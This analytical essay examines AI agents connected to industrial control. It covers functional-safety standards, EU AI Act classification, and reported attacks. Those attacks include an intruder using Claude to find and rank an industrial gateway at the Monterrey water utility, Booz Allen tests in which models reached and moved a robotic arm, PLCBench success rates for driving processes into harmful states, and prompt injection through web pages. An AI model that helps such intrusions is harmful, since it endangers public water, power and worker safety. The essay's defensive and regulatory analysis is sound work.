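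Even if it is perfect, the check can approve a command a moment before somebody reaches into the machine, so the light curtain has to stop the motor by itself. If it does, a wrongly approved command injures nobody, but safety then depends on the curtain working.

### What a safety certificate covers

Functional safety is the engineering discipline that makes protections such as the light curtain reliable enough for the hazard they guard against. IEC 61508 is the general standard, and IEC 61511 applies its principles to process plants such as refineries and chemical works. Both standards are built around the safety function, which detects a dangerous condition and brings the equipment to a safe state. A typical safety function uses a pressure sensor, a dedicated safety controller and a valve that cuts off the feed.

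Each safety function has a safety integrity level (SIL) from 1 to 4. IEC 61508 defines the levels by how often the function may fail dangerously, with one scale for functions that have to act no more than once a year and another for functions that act more often or continuously.

| Level | Average probability of failing when needed | Dangerous failures per hour, if needed often or continuously |
|---|---|---|
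| SIL 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

These figures cover random hardware failures, such as a valve that sticks. Nobody can look up a rate for design and software mistakes, so the standards try to prevent them by prescribing how engineers specify, review and test the system.

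IEC 61511 also requires the protective system to be separate enough from ordinary control that a fault in one can't defeat the other. Plants often give the protective system its own sensors, controllers and valves. This is the most developed form of the independent limit, as long as the agent can't reach the computer that programs the safety controller.

An agent confined to ordinary control does not formally affect the certificate, which covers the sensor, the safety controller and the valve. Changing a setpoint alters none of these, so the assessor does not need to know that the agent exists.

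### More work for the same protection

Engineers call each occasion on which a safety function has to act a demand. For rare demands, the frequency of accidents is roughly

*F* = *D* × *P*,

where *D* is the number of demands a year and *P* is the probability that the function fails when needed. The certificate speaks only for *P*.

Suppose the pressure in a reactor rises dangerously once every ten years, and a SIL 2 trip fails to stop it with probability 0.005. The accident frequency is 0.1 × 0.005 = 0.0005 a year, or once in 2,000 years, which is well within the owner's target of once in 1,000 years. Now an agent starts adjusting setpoints to save energy and causes four extra demands every ten years. The demand rate *D* rises from 0.1 to 0.5 a year, and the accident frequency rises to 0.5 × 0.005 = 0.0025 a year, or once in 400 years. The trip is as reliable as before and still SIL 2, but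 the accident frequency is now two and a half times the target. To stay within the target, the agent could add at most one demand every ten years.

An agent can cause a demand by taking a wrong action, as with the drained stripper. It can also cause demands without making any identifiable mistake, by running the plant closer to its limits to save money, so that ordinary disturbances reach the trip point more often. Demands can also become more frequent if operators stop responding to alarms. Safety studies often assume that an operator who responds to an alarm will prevent nine out of ten of the events it warns about. *OperAItor*'s interface lets the agent acknowledge alarms, and if operators come to leave them to it, the plant loses that layer of protection.

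An agent can also reduce the number of demands. In the acetone plant, the best set-ups cut plant stops from 18 to 5. Whether an agent raises or lowers the number depends heavily on the control already in place. Alhazmi's agents greatly improved on basic control but did not help avoid trips where full conventional control was working.

The available experiments can't provide a reliable estimate of *D*. Alhazmi's 60 runs that needed no help total 2,880 hours, about a third of a year, and the agents caused one trip during them. That works out to about three extra demands a year, but a rate based on a single event is little more than a guess, and real plants are disturbed less often than the plant in these runs.

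Under IEC 61511, designers must assume that ordinary control fails dangerously at least once every 100,000 hours, or about 11 years, unless it meets the safety standard itself. Operators must also compare the actual number of demands with the number that the safety study assumed. But this comparison can reveal extra demands only after they happen, and in the reactor example the agent could run for two or three years before causing its first extra trip. It is therefore sensible to redo the safety study before connecting the agent.

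### Certify the agent, or keep it above the certified parts?

Standards bodies have started to write rules for AI in functional safety, mostly for AI inside the safety function. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024) covers three cases: AI as part of a safety function, AI as a tool for developing one, and conventional safety functions that protect equipment controlled by AI. The third case fits the simulated acetone plant well. The document is a technical report, so nobody can certify a product against it.

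ISO and IEC are preparing a more detailed specification, TS 22440. BSI's *New Work Item Proposal* describes the specification's second part as guidance, which again includes conventional protection for systems that use AI. According to ISO/IEC's project record, the comment period on the third part, which gives examples, closed in April 2026.

IEC 61508 is also changing. The second edition is still in force, and The 61508 Association expects the third in early 2027, according to its *Standards Development*. A draft published for comment by BSI, the British standards body, sorts AI software into technology classes. Broadly, class I is software that engineers can develop and assess with existing safety standards. Class II needs additional methods, and class III has no adequate methods yet. The draft applies to class I directly and to class II only together with the extra requirements in TS 22440.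 A general-purpose language model would be difficult to place in class I, since nobody can review its behaviour as they would review a control program. IEC's list of changes describes the treatment of AI as a clarification of scope that adds few requirements and refers to outside guidance.

According to Zhang, existing standards assume that engineers can analyse control logic exhaustively, which isn't possible for an agent that accepts any instruction in ordinary language. That leaves two options, both of which Zhang regards as open research problems. Standards could accept statistical evidence, as has begun to happen with self-driving vehicles. Alternatively, engineers could build the plant from deterministic parts that assessors can certify in the usual way, and confine the agent to a level above them.

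There is a reasonable case for judging agents by statistical evidence. IEC 61508 already uses probabilities for hardware and accepts operating history as evidence for some existing components. If an agent has run safely for long enough, it seems perverse to reject it because nobody can explain each decision, especially if the human operators it replaces were less safe.

If an agent runs for *T* hours without a failure, one can be 95 per cent confident that its failure rate is below about 3/*T*. Showing that an agent in continuous control meets even the upper limit of SIL 2, 10⁻⁶ dangerous failures an hour, would therefore take three million hours without a failure, or about 340 years. The hours could be pooled across plants, but only if the plants were similar and the model stayed the same throughout. Vyas, Gill and colleagues (2026), in *A Tutorial on Autonomous Fault-Tolerant Control Using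 Knowledge-Grounded LLM Agents*, warn that cloud models may change without notice. The calculation would also not hold if an attacker planted instructions, because the resulting failures would not be random.

The tutorial's design confines the agent, which can propose actions but has no authority to execute them. A validator matched to the plant has to accept each one. If the agent runs out of attempts, an engineered fallback takes over, unlike in the heater experiment. The interlocks stay in place underneath. In *Integrating Large Language Model Agents with Digital Twins for Industrial Autonomous Systems*, Xia (2026) also finds that people still have to intervene in safety-critical conditions.

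On present evidence, confinement is the better choice because it relies on protections that engineers know how to test. It still requires a statistical estimate of how many demands the agent will add, but that is much easier to measure. In the reactor example, the agent could add up to one demand every ten years, and by the same rule, 30 years of operation without an extra demand would be enough to show that it stays below this limit. Thirty similar plants could collect that evidence in a year. Vyas and colleagues already consider it non-negotiable to log every proposal with the validator's verdict and the outcome. Operators could match this log against their record of trips to see which demands followed an agent's action.

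## Intrusions: the Monterrey water utility and tests of AI agents on industrial networks

In the factory experiments, the plant's owner or the researchers connected the model to the equipment and could decide what it was allowed to do. An intruder can use the same models on a network without the owner's consent. Expert Insights' *Anthropic’s Claude Helped Adversary Map OT Path During Mexican Water Utility Breach* (2026) reports that this happened in January 2026 at the water utility of Monterrey in northern Mexico, which serves roughly five million people.

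### The gateway in Monterrey

The intrusion was part of a campaign between December 2025 and February 2026, in which an unknown attacker broke into the utility and 11 Mexican government organisations. Researchers at Gambit Security, a cybersecurity company, recovered a large collection of the attacker's files and asked Dragos, which specialises in industrial systems, to examine those about the utility. Dragos' *AI in the Breach* draws on more than 350 of these files, mostly malicious scripts written by AI.

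The attacker used Anthropic's Claude to plan the intrusion and to build and run the tools, and OpenAI's GPT models to sort the collected data and write it up in Spanish. The main program Claude wrote was 17,000 lines long, and Claude kept revising it based on what had worked. Dragos found nothing new in the techniques, but the attacker did in hours what would normally take days or weeks.

Once inside the utility's office network, the attacker told Claude to survey it. Without being asked to look for industrial systems, Claude found a server running an industrial gateway, which passes data between plant equipment and business systems and has a web interface for monitoring and control. SecurityWeek's *Claude AI Guided Hackers Toward OT Assets During Water Utility Intrusion* reports that Claude identified the gateway, rated it as valuable because of its link to critical infrastructure, and recommended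 it as a priority. Two rounds of automated login attempts failed, and the attacker moved on to steal data elsewhere. Dragos found no evidence that anyone had reached the control systems or seen how the plant was running.

So no pump or valve moved in Monterrey. The case rests on the attacker's own files, so it is good evidence that a model can supply OT knowledge that an attacker lacks. It is harder to tell how much difference that knowledge made. An experienced intruder might have spotted the gateway too, and the files aren't enough to fully establish what the attacker knew or wanted.

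Dragos sells monitoring for industrial networks and advertises it on the download page for its full report, *AI-Assisted Compromise of Mexican Water Utility with OT Implications*. Its advice that owners can no longer rely on prevention alone suits that business. The advice may be right, but Monterrey is mixed evidence for it, because prevention failed in the office network but a login page with a single password then kept the attacker out of the gateway. Dragos also writes, against its commercial interest, that it has not seen attackers use AI to disrupt industrial systems autonomously. WaterISAC, the water sector's information-sharing body, also writes in *AI-Assisted Water Utility Intrusion Underscores Growing OT Exposure Risk* that such attacks are not yet autonomous.

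### From finding equipment to moving it

By August, attackers were using AI against the controllers themselves, the US National Security Agency, CISA and three other agencies warned in *Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs* (2026). Unnamed actors had used AI to write scripts, disguised as monitoring tools, that can read and change a PLC's memory and control program. Their targets included factories, energy companies and water utilities in the United States. The targeted models include the S7-1500, the type used in the motor-speed demonstrator, and its safety versions. If an intruder can rewrite a safety controller, the limits it enforces are no longer an independent safeguard.

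The agencies judge that the actors are probably studying their targets and preparing for later disruption. *U.S. Agencies Warn of Hackers Actively Attacking Siemens S7 PLCs*, from the Center for Infrastructure Security in the Era of AI, also describes mainly reconnaissance and testing, with no confirmed destructive attacks. The advisory doesn't say how many sites the actors reached or how the agencies know that AI wrote the scripts. A finished script runs without a model, so the advisory is evidence that AI helped people write tools, not that an agent chose each command.

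Attackers disrupted water and wastewater utilities in at least seven US states this year, causing flooding and loss of pressure (Pogorelec, 2026, *Frontier AI cleared every OT attack goal Booz Allen set*). Infosecurity Magazine's *ICS Operators Warned of AI-Driven Attacks on Siemens PLCs* says the Siemens activity is probably connected to reports in early August that suspected Iranian state-backed hackers had targeted water systems in several states. That is a reason to take the advisory seriously, but it doesn't establish that AI played a part in the flooding.

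Models acted on their own in a test that Booz Allen, a US consultancy, ran in its Virginia laboratory. The isolated testbed imitated a factory, with hundreds of office and industrial devices, real controllers, a SCADA system, a motor drive and a robotic arm. The models received the network's boundaries but no engineering documents. They met every objective across eight scenarios (Townsend, 2026, *AI Agents Navigate Unfamiliar OT Systems and Move Equipment in Minutes*). In the last scenario, they took control of the robotic arm and moved it. In one run, they got from the edge of the network to the control zone in just over 16 minutes.

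Some defences worked for a while. One controller at first rejected a command to stop, and in one run a local setting blocked a remote motor start. Firewalls and other tools slowed the models or flagged unusual activity, but the models often found another route. In one scenario, a single SCADA gateway had live connections to 14 devices, including every PLC the model had identified, so controlling it gave the model a path to all of them.

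The test shows that current models can get from a breached perimeter to moving machinery in a realistic plant. The models met each goal, but that doesn't establish how often they would succeed. The rules also required a person's approval before any physical action, so the arm's movement was not fully autonomous. Booz Allen also has a commercial interest in such findings. Its *Cyber-Physical Defense Operations* advertises the same laboratory alongside the company's security services, and in September Booz Allen (2026) released another report on AI attackers together with a product for countering them.

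Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, at universities in China and the UK, report a success rate in *PLCBench* (2026). They had four real PLCs, made by Siemens, Schneider, Beckhoff and Mitsubishi, each control four simulated processes, such as a heated vessel or a set of connected tanks. An agent received the PLC's network address, a description of the process and a harmful goal. It had an hour and 100 actions to reach the goal and hold it for 30 seconds. Before the tests, the researchers checked that each process would not enter the harmful condition if left alone, and that a prepared script could cause it. They scored the agents from separate recordings of the process, so an agent could not pass by claiming success.

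Five models each tried the 16 combinations three times, for a total of 240 runs. Of these, 75 (31 per cent) produced a sustained physical effect in the simulation.

| Model | Successful runs, of 48 | Combinations with at least one success, of 16 | Combinations with three successes, of 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.5 | 38 | 16 | 9 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 15 | 10 | 1 |
| Kimi K2.7 | 9 | 4 | 2 |
| Sonnet 5 | 8 | 5 | 0 |
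| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 5 | 3 | 0 |

The average does not show the wide gap between GPT 5.5 and the other models, and newer models have since come out. Refusals counted as failures, so a low score may partly reflect refusals rather than a lack of ability.

In 98 runs the agent never obtained a valid reading from the PLC. In 137 it changed a value that the process depended on, but in 62 of those it could not produce and sustain the full effect, often because the ordinary control loop and built-in protections counteracted the change. A controller can therefore accept a harmful command without lasting harm to the process. After a relevant change, agents reached the goal 64 per cent of the time with a fuller view of the process and 44 per cent with a limited one. The state information that a safety check needs also helps an attacker, so owners have a reason to guard read access as well as write access.

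The study does not test how an intruder reaches a PLC, because every agent started with the PLC already within reach. It also provides little evidence about independent safety systems. The goal for the heated process was a temperature above 130 °C, and a trip forced cooling above 135 °C, so a successful agent had to keep the temperature between the two, where the trip would not activate. Whether 132 °C would damage anything depends on the plant.

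### The same command, with permission

If the login attempts in Monterrey had worked and Claude had then stopped a pump, the attacker would have committed a crime even before the pump stopped. The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act punishes several kinds of access "without authorization", and it separately covers anyone who knowingly sends a command and thereby intentionally causes damage without authorisation. A 2013 EU directive requires member states to punish intentional attacks on information systems "without right". Mexico's federal criminal code also makes lack of authorisation part of the offence.

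Now suppose the utility gives a password to its own agent, installed to cut the electricity bill, and the agent stops the same pump. The controller receives an identical message and the same streets lose water pressure. This time there is no computer crime, because the utility authorised the access and nobody intended any damage. The US Supreme Court read the access rule narrowly in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), holding that a person entitled to use certain data on a computer doesn't break the rule by using them for an improper purpose. The utility may still have broken its duty to supply water, which applies whoever sent the command.

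A planted instruction falls between these cases. An outsider who hides a command in a web page never logs in to the plant, because the utility's agent does so with a valid password. The outsider has probably still committed a crime, since the US Act covers causing the transmission of a damaging command, but the plant's records would show only its own agent's activity.

The EU's NIS2 Directive depends less on a break-in, because it covers accidents as well as attacks. It applies mainly to medium-sized and large organisations in listed sectors, including energy, drinking water and parts of manufacturing. They must manage the risks to their networks and information systems and give a first warning of any significant incident within 24 hours. An incident is an event that compromises the availability, authenticity, integrity or confidentiality of data or of the systems' services. If an EU utility's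 own agent cut off a district's water, the utility would probably have to report it, because a service had become unavailable. If the agent ran a pump so hard that it wore out early, the utility would probably have nothing to report, because the data would still be authentic and the systems available. An office block like the one in the heating example is usually outside the listed sectors.

IEC 62443, a series of security standards for industrial control systems, is voluntary unless a contract or a law requires it. It divides a plant into zones and gives each a target security level from 1 to 4, based on the attacker it should withstand. Level 2 is meant for attackers with generic skills, and level 3 for those with skills specific to industrial control. The Monterrey intrusion weakens that distinction, because an attacker who showed no real knowledge of OT got that knowledge from Claude.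 An owner who chose level 2 on the grounds that few criminals understand PLCs has reason to reconsider.

This scale doesn't fit the utility's own agent well. Level 1 covers casual or accidental violations, which would include an agent that strays into a system without permission, but stopping the pump wasn't a violation because the owner had allowed it.

### What security duties still do

Access control is the strongest of the remaining constraints. The Siemens advisory advises owners to protect controllers with passwords, restrict write access, and let only approved workstations program them. Above its lowest level, IEC 62443 treats software processes as users, so an owner has to identify the agent and enforce its permissions separately. A proper review would have stopped the heating agent from writing to every BACnet device it could reach, but not from setting the third floor to 15 °C,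 because changing that setpoint was its job. Taukoor and colleagues' proof also applies to access rules that check the sender and the command but not the machine's state.

Segmentation means dividing a network so that a computer in one part cannot freely reach another. It would keep an office assistant from reaching the pumps unless somebody opened a path, and under IEC 62443 that path needs its own protection. An owner who connects an agent to a plant chooses to open such a path. An MCP server for plant equipment has much the same function as the gateway that Claude found in Monterrey, and an intruder's model could find it in the same way. If the server connects through a SCADA gateway like the one in Booz Allen's laboratory, the owner's agent may also gain a path to 14 devices when it needs only one.

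Logging has a different weakness. The advisory suggests alerts for changes outside maintenance hours, changes without a work order, and connections that look automated. An authorised agent that adjusts pumps at three in the morning would set off all of these. The owner will probably exempt it to spare staff the constant alarms, and an intruder who takes over or imitates the agent is then exempt too. The log still helps to reconstruct what happened if the agent has its own account rather than using an engineer's.

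Even a security tool can cause damage while acting within its permissions. Pogorelec (2026), in *Turn it off and on again, but for critical infrastructure*, describes a research system that reads six counts of network traffic and decides whether to reboot a live industrial process. If it mistakes normal traffic for an attack, it may interrupt production just as an attacker would.

A few rules do start from consequences, such as NERC's security standards, which are based on what a misused device could do to the grid within 15 minutes. CISA and its partners wrote guidance for owners who deliberately add AI to OT, but it is only advisory. One requirement in IEC 62443 would suit the pump well. It says the control system must support approval by two people for actions that could seriously affect the process, a check that would apply equally to the utility's agent and an intruder. But the requirement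 appears only at level 4, which is meant to protect against highly motivated attackers with extensive resources, and a utility worried about its own energy-saving software would have little reason to choose that level.

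## EU law: the AI Act's "safety component" test

Under the EU's AI Act, the strictness of the rules depends on what an AI system is for and, in some cases, on what happens if it goes wrong, whereas computer-crime and security law mostly depends on whether a command came from someone with permission. The Act's definition of an AI system includes software whose outputs "can influence physical or virtual environments", which clearly covers an agent that closes a valve. But the demanding requirements, such as risk management, logging, human oversight and cybersecurity, apply only to high-risk systems. An agent that controls equipment usually counts as high-risk only if it is a "safety component", a term the EU redefined in July 2026.

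### Two routes to high-risk status

Article 6(1), the product route, covers AI in products that already have to meet the EU safety laws listed in Annex I of the Act. These laws deal with lifts, toys, pressure equipment, gas appliances, radio equipment and medical devices, among others. The AI system must be such a product itself or a safety component of one. The product must also need a third-party conformity assessment, in which an independent body checks it before it goes on sale.

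Article 6(2), the infrastructure route, covers the uses listed in Annex III. Most of these concern decisions about people, such as hiring and policing. Point 2 covers safety components in the management and operation of critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, and the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity.

Most of the duties fall on the provider, the company that develops a system and puts it on the market under its own name. The deployer, the organisation that uses the system, has fewer duties, including following the instructions and assigning somebody to oversee the system.

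None of these duties applies yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amendment known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the infrastructure route and 2 August 2028 for the product route. A system already on the market by then has to comply only if its design changes significantly, although systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless. Suppliers of agents may replace the underlying model every few months, and it is unclear whether that counts as a significant change. Of the technical standards that would show providers how to comply, only the one on quality management had been published by October 2026, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline its research service keeps up to date.

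### What the amendment changed

Before July, a part of a product or AI system was a safety component under Article 3(14) if it fulfilled "a safety function" (the purpose test in the table) or if it was a part "the failure or malfunctioning of which endangers the health and safety" of people or property (the failure test). The Act didn't define "safety function".

| | Before the amendment | Since 27 July 2026 |
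|---|---|---|
| Purpose test | The component fulfils a safety function | The same, but its intended purpose must be to prevent or mitigate risks to the health and safety of people or property |
| Failure test | The component's failure or malfunction endangers the health and safety of people or property | Unchanged |
| Systems that optimise or automate | No special rule | Article 6(1a) excludes those used solely for non-safety aspects of such tasks; Article 6(1b) brings back any whose failure would endanger health and safety |

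According to recital 7 in the amendment's introduction, the provider determines the intended purpose, and a system meant solely for performance optimisation, service efficiency, automation or convenience has no safety function. Read alone, this suggests that an agent that only saves energy can never be a safety component.

Recital 7 narrows the purpose test, but Article 3(14) keeps the failure test as an alternative. Article 6(1b) also applies "notwithstanding" the exclusion of optimisers. A system whose failure would endanger people therefore still qualifies, even if its provider never gave it a protective purpose, so a provider can't rely on the exclusion without working out what a failure would do.

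The Act is less clear about damage to property. Article 3(14) mentions it, but Article 6(1b) mentions only health and safety, so an energy-saving agent that could flood an empty warehouse without hurting anyone may stay excluded. A lawyer could argue, however, that the exclusion never applied because flooding a warehouse is not a "non-safety related" matter.

### The Commission's draft guidelines

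The European Commission published its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), which include dozens of examples, seven weeks before Parliament and Council signed the amendment. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means. But providers, who classify their own systems, and the national authorities that supervise them will probably start from this document. The consultation closed on 23 July, and the Commission plans to adopt the final version by the end of 2026, according to *EU AI Act High Risk Classification 2026*, a guide from the compliance software company Secure Privacy. No final version appears to have been published by early December.

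For products, the European Commission treats software as a safety component if it meets either the purpose test or the failure test, though a merely theoretical danger doesn't satisfy the failure test. For example, software that tunes the burner of a household gas appliance to save fuel has no protective purpose, but it is still a safety component if the design means that a failure could produce carbon monoxide or cause a fire or an explosion. Software that schedules the heating around a family's habits isn't one if a failure would only leave them uncomfortable or raise their bill. The Commission applies the same reasoning to software that times lift doors and software that decides where a farm machine sprays chemicals.

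In the draft, failure broadly includes wrong outputs, loss of function, delays and drifting performance, whether the cause is inside or outside the product. GPT-5 produced a wrong output when it lost a minus sign and sped up a motor it should have slowed. An instruction that an attacker planted in a web page would probably count as an outside cause. But if a manager orders an agent to hold an unsafe temperature and it complies, the agent has worked as designed, so it is hard to call this a failure. NERC's 15-minute test for the US grid avoids this problem because it also covers misuse.

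The European Commission takes a narrower view of infrastructure. There, it would classify an AI system as a safety component "only if" the system performs one of six functions:

- detecting situations that may directly lead to physical harm or damage
- detecting a need for maintenance or inspection, where neglect may lead to harm
- preventing harm, for example by blocking a start-up after abnormal behaviour
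- controlling or limiting possible harm
- reducing the consequences of harm, for example by triggering a safe stop
- controlling or supervising another system that performs a safety function.

This list omits the failure test. Software that operates a water main's valves to save energy serves none of the listed functions, even if a fault could burst the main. Recital 55 of the AI Act partly supports the Commission. It describes safety components of infrastructure as systems that directly protect infrastructure or people but aren't needed for the infrastructure to function. But Article 6(1b) is more recent, has the force of law and makes no exception for infrastructure. The better reading is that the failure test applies on both routes, and the final guidelines ought to drop "only if". The Commission's *AI Act* overview for the general public already describes safety components in infrastructure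 as ones whose failure could put citizens' life and health at risk.

### Advice, control and the missing principle

The Commission's infrastructure examples are hard to reconcile. Software that analyses traffic data to improve the flow is not high-risk, partly because it "does not directly trigger changes" that may affect safety, and partly because traffic systems can function without it. The second reason is odd, since under recital 55 being unnecessary for the system to function is a mark of a safety component. The Commission counts a system that detects heavy objects on weak bridges as high-risk, even though it notes that the bridge can be managed without it.

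The point about triggering changes is more useful, because it separates advice from control. This distinction explains why the Commission doesn't count a system that warns a grid control room of coming outages as a safety component. The system only gives operators more options, and a false warning causes no outage. The Commission doesn't discuss missed warnings, which are more dangerous than false ones if operators have stopped watching for outages themselves.

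Elsewhere the draft departs from this distinction. The European Commission states that human involvement does not affect whether a system's purpose falls within Annex III. It counts a real-time translation tool for transport staff and drivers as high-risk, though the tool does not control any equipment. Software that detects anomalies in grid data to support decisions on load distribution or shutdown is high-risk, but software that flags anomalies for an operator to check is not. An assistant that explains alarms to grid operators, like the one EPRI offers, could fall into either category. The draft also lists maintenance software among the six safety functions, yet its examples exclude such software for roads and gas pipelines because other safeguards exist.

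The Commission asks providers to consider whether a backup could prevent the harm. Considering backups is sensible, because a failure that an interlock reliably stops doesn't endanger anyone. It also rewards owners who install independent limits. The weakness is that the agent then falls outside the AI Act because of a protection that the Act doesn't require anyone to maintain.

A provider can't avoid high-risk classification by splitting an agent into modules that each look harmless. Article 6(3) exempts some Annex III systems that do only narrow procedural or preparatory tasks, such as sorting documents. But where linked actions together serve a high-risk purpose, the Commission judges them as one system, and it gives agentic AI as an example. An agent that only reads sensors would therefore lose the exemption if it sent its data to a second agent that closed valves for a high-risk purpose.

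### Who runs the infrastructure

In its overview of the infrastructure rules, the European Commission gives two conditions for a system to be high-risk. The system must be a safety component, and its use must concern one of the listed kinds of infrastructure. A few pages later, the Commission adds that the system's user must be a "critical entity", an organisation that a member state has formally identified under the Critical Entities Resilience Directive, a 2022 law on protecting essential services. The Commission bases this third condition on the AI Act's definition of critical infrastructure, which refers to that directive.

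Under this condition, two water companies could run identical software on identical pumps, and only the one on its government's list would be using a high-risk system. A provider may not know which customers are on the list, since member states don't have to disclose it to suppliers. The Commission replies that a provider can choose to meet the requirements for everyone, and that a critical entity can demand compliance in its contracts without giving the reason. That probably works for a large utility with a procurement department, but it works less well if an engineer there connects an agent from a free package, because then there is no contract in which to demand compliance.

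The condition also reflects size, which a product test can't. A fault at a utility that serves a million people matters more than the same fault at one that serves a village, and governments are better placed than software companies to know which utilities are essential. But the list identifies organisations rather than what their software can do, so a company that isn't on it could still control enough equipment to disturb a grid.

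### Four agents

The table applies the amended Act and the draft guidelines to four agents.

| Agent | Protective purpose? | Could a failure endanger people? | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heating optimiser in an office | No | Rarely | Not high-risk |
| Battery dispatcher | No | Possibly, with a large fleet | Probably not high-risk; open if a critical entity runs it |
| Traffic-light controller | Yes, in the Commission's view | Yes | High-risk if a critical entity runs it |
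| General-purpose agent with a building's API key | No | Depends on what the key opens | Usually not high-risk; uncertain for lifts and gas burners |

**The heating optimiser** doesn't meet the purpose test because its provider sells it to save energy. It doesn't meet the failure test in an ordinary office either, where a mistake means a cold room or a high bill. It also doesn't qualify through the infrastructure route, since "supply of heating" means district heating and cooling, not a building's own boiler.

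A care home is different, because a cold night can endanger a frail resident. The European Commission accepts that a thermostat may be a safety component depending on its design and foreseeable use, particularly around children or vulnerable people, but it would probably still not be high-risk. A smart thermostat typically comes under the law on radio equipment, which lets manufacturers assess electrical and physical safety themselves. Under the amendment's Article 6(1c), an independent check that a product needs solely for other reasons, such as radio interference, does not count towards high-risk status. The optimiser could thus meet the full definition of a safety component and still be subject to none of the requirements for high-risk systems.

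**The battery dispatcher** is in a sector the Act covers, because the Commission's list of electricity services includes storage, demand response and the aggregation of small units. Its purpose is to earn money, so it is a safety component only if it meets the failure test. A single battery normally has its own protection against overheating, which the dispatcher can't override, but one wrong command to a large fleet of home batteries could unbalance the grid.

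Whether that would endanger people depends partly on the grid. Virginia's grid withstood July's record loss of load, but a small island grid might black out. The closest example in the draft is a forecast of grid imbalances that could mislead traders and affect stability. The Commission doesn't count it as a safety component because it sees no direct link between the forecast and the harm. A dispatcher has a more direct link because its output is the command itself. A strict authority could therefore classify a large fleet's dispatcher as high-risk under Article 6(1b) if the fleet's operator is a critical entity. The product route to high-risk status is of little use here because Annex I doesn't include the EU's laws on batteries or low-voltage equipment.

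**The traffic-light controller** is the easiest case. The European Commission lists a system that monitors traffic and adjusts the lights as high-risk because it limits possible harm to people and vehicles. For a related system that also communicates with road users, its reasons include the collisions and blocked ambulances that a malfunction could cause. The Commission is applying the failure test there, despite the words "only if". Signal controllers normally have a separate safeguard against showing green in two conflicting directions. The Commission doesn't mention this safeguard, although its advice on backups would make it relevant. The rules would apply from December 2027 to a road authority that its government has identified as critical, but not to a town that uses the same software and hasn't been identified as critical.

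**General-purpose agents** are the hardest to classify because their providers sell them without a specific purpose. According to the European Commission, if a provider presents a system as broadly useful and doesn't consistently exclude high-risk uses, the system's purpose includes those uses, especially where they are feasible and foreseeable. An exclusion in the terms of service is not enough if the marketing promotes the excluded use. A company that advertises an agent for any software with an API may therefore have a high-risk system on the market before any customer connects it to equipment.

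If the provider has properly excluded such uses, responsibility can move to whoever connects the agent. Under Article 25, anyone who changes a system's purpose so that it becomes high-risk takes on the provider's duties. Giving an agent control of an office's heating doesn't make it high-risk. But the same access key often gives access to everything on a building's control network. If that includes lift doors or a gas burner, the owner may have unintentionally made the agent a safety component of a regulated product.

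It is uncertain whether the Act goes this far. An agent that somebody connects to a lift years after it went into service is hardly part of the lift the manufacturer sold. But the European Commission accepts that an add-on or a remote service can be a safety component. It is also preparing separate guidelines on Article 25, and these matter more for this kind of agent than the guidelines on classification.

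An owner who does become the provider may get little help. The amendment requires the original provider to supply documentation, known failure modes and technical access, unless it has clearly specified that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one, as a cautious AI company will. Component suppliers must also agree in writing to help a high-risk system's provider comply, but free and open-source tools are exempt, including the BACnet package from the heating example. The owner would then have to document the model and the BACnet package, even though neither supplier would have to help.

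The amendment mentions agentic AI in a list of codes that assessment bodies use to declare which technologies they can examine. The code does not affect whether an agent is high-risk.

### Machinery moves to Section B

The amendment moved machinery from Section A to Section B of the AI Act's Annex I. For products under the laws in Section A, providers of high-risk AI must meet the Act's requirements directly. For products under the laws in Section B, such as cars and aircraft, the requirements apply only through the product's own law.

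The Commission must now add AI requirements to the Machinery Regulation, a 2023 law that applies from January 2027. The European Parliament and Council have told it to reflect the AI Act's rules, such as those on risk management, logging, human oversight, quality management and the reporting of serious incidents. These additions must apply by 2 August 2028, when the AI Act's product route starts to apply to other products, so machinery shouldn't be left without AI rules once other products have them.

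The list of provisions that the Commission must reflect omits Article 26 of the AI Act, which contains the deployer's duties. A factory that uses a high-risk AI system in a machine will therefore have no duty under the AI Act to assign a competent person to oversee it, unless the Commission adds one. Workplace safety law still applies to the employer, but it was not written with agents in mind.

The Machinery Regulation already covers safety software, including software sold separately from the machine. Its definition of a safety component is narrower than the AI Act's because the software must have a safety function and its failure must endanger people, whereas under the AI Act either is enough. Manufacturers of software that performs a safety function must assess its risks, show that it meets the regulation's safety requirements and supply instructions. An independent body must also assess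 safety components whose behaviour evolves through machine learning. It is debatable whether that category includes a language model that doesn't change after training.

Control systems must withstand foreseeable malicious interference, and manufacturers must make it possible to trace the versions of safety software uploaded in the previous five years. These rules would help an investigator find out whether a person or a software agent had altered a light curtain's program.

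The most useful rule for agents requires manufacturers to design every new machine, with or without AI, so that connecting another device to it, including a remote one, doesn't lead to a hazardous situation. This is close to a legal requirement for an independent limit. An agent counts as a remote connection, so a press has to stay safe even if an agent sends it a dangerous speed. The rule doesn't apply to machines that were already on the market, and factories keep machines for decades.

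An owner who connects an agent to a machine could also become its legal manufacturer if doing so is a "substantial modification". The change can be purely digital, but it qualifies only if the machine's manufacturer did not foresee it and it creates a new hazard or increases a risk enough that the machine needs new protective measures. Letting an agent choose among permitted speeds would rarely qualify, but giving it write access to the control program might, particularly if the existing guards relied on that program to keep the speed low.

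### Why the legislators narrowed the test

The European Parliament and Council say they changed the definition mainly for clarity. In their view, providers couldn't tell from the old definition whether a system was a safety component, and it risked classifying systems as high-risk when the danger didn't justify it. They postponed the rules because standards and national authorities weren't ready on time, which had made compliance more expensive than expected. They moved machinery so that two overlapping laws wouldn't apply to the same machine.

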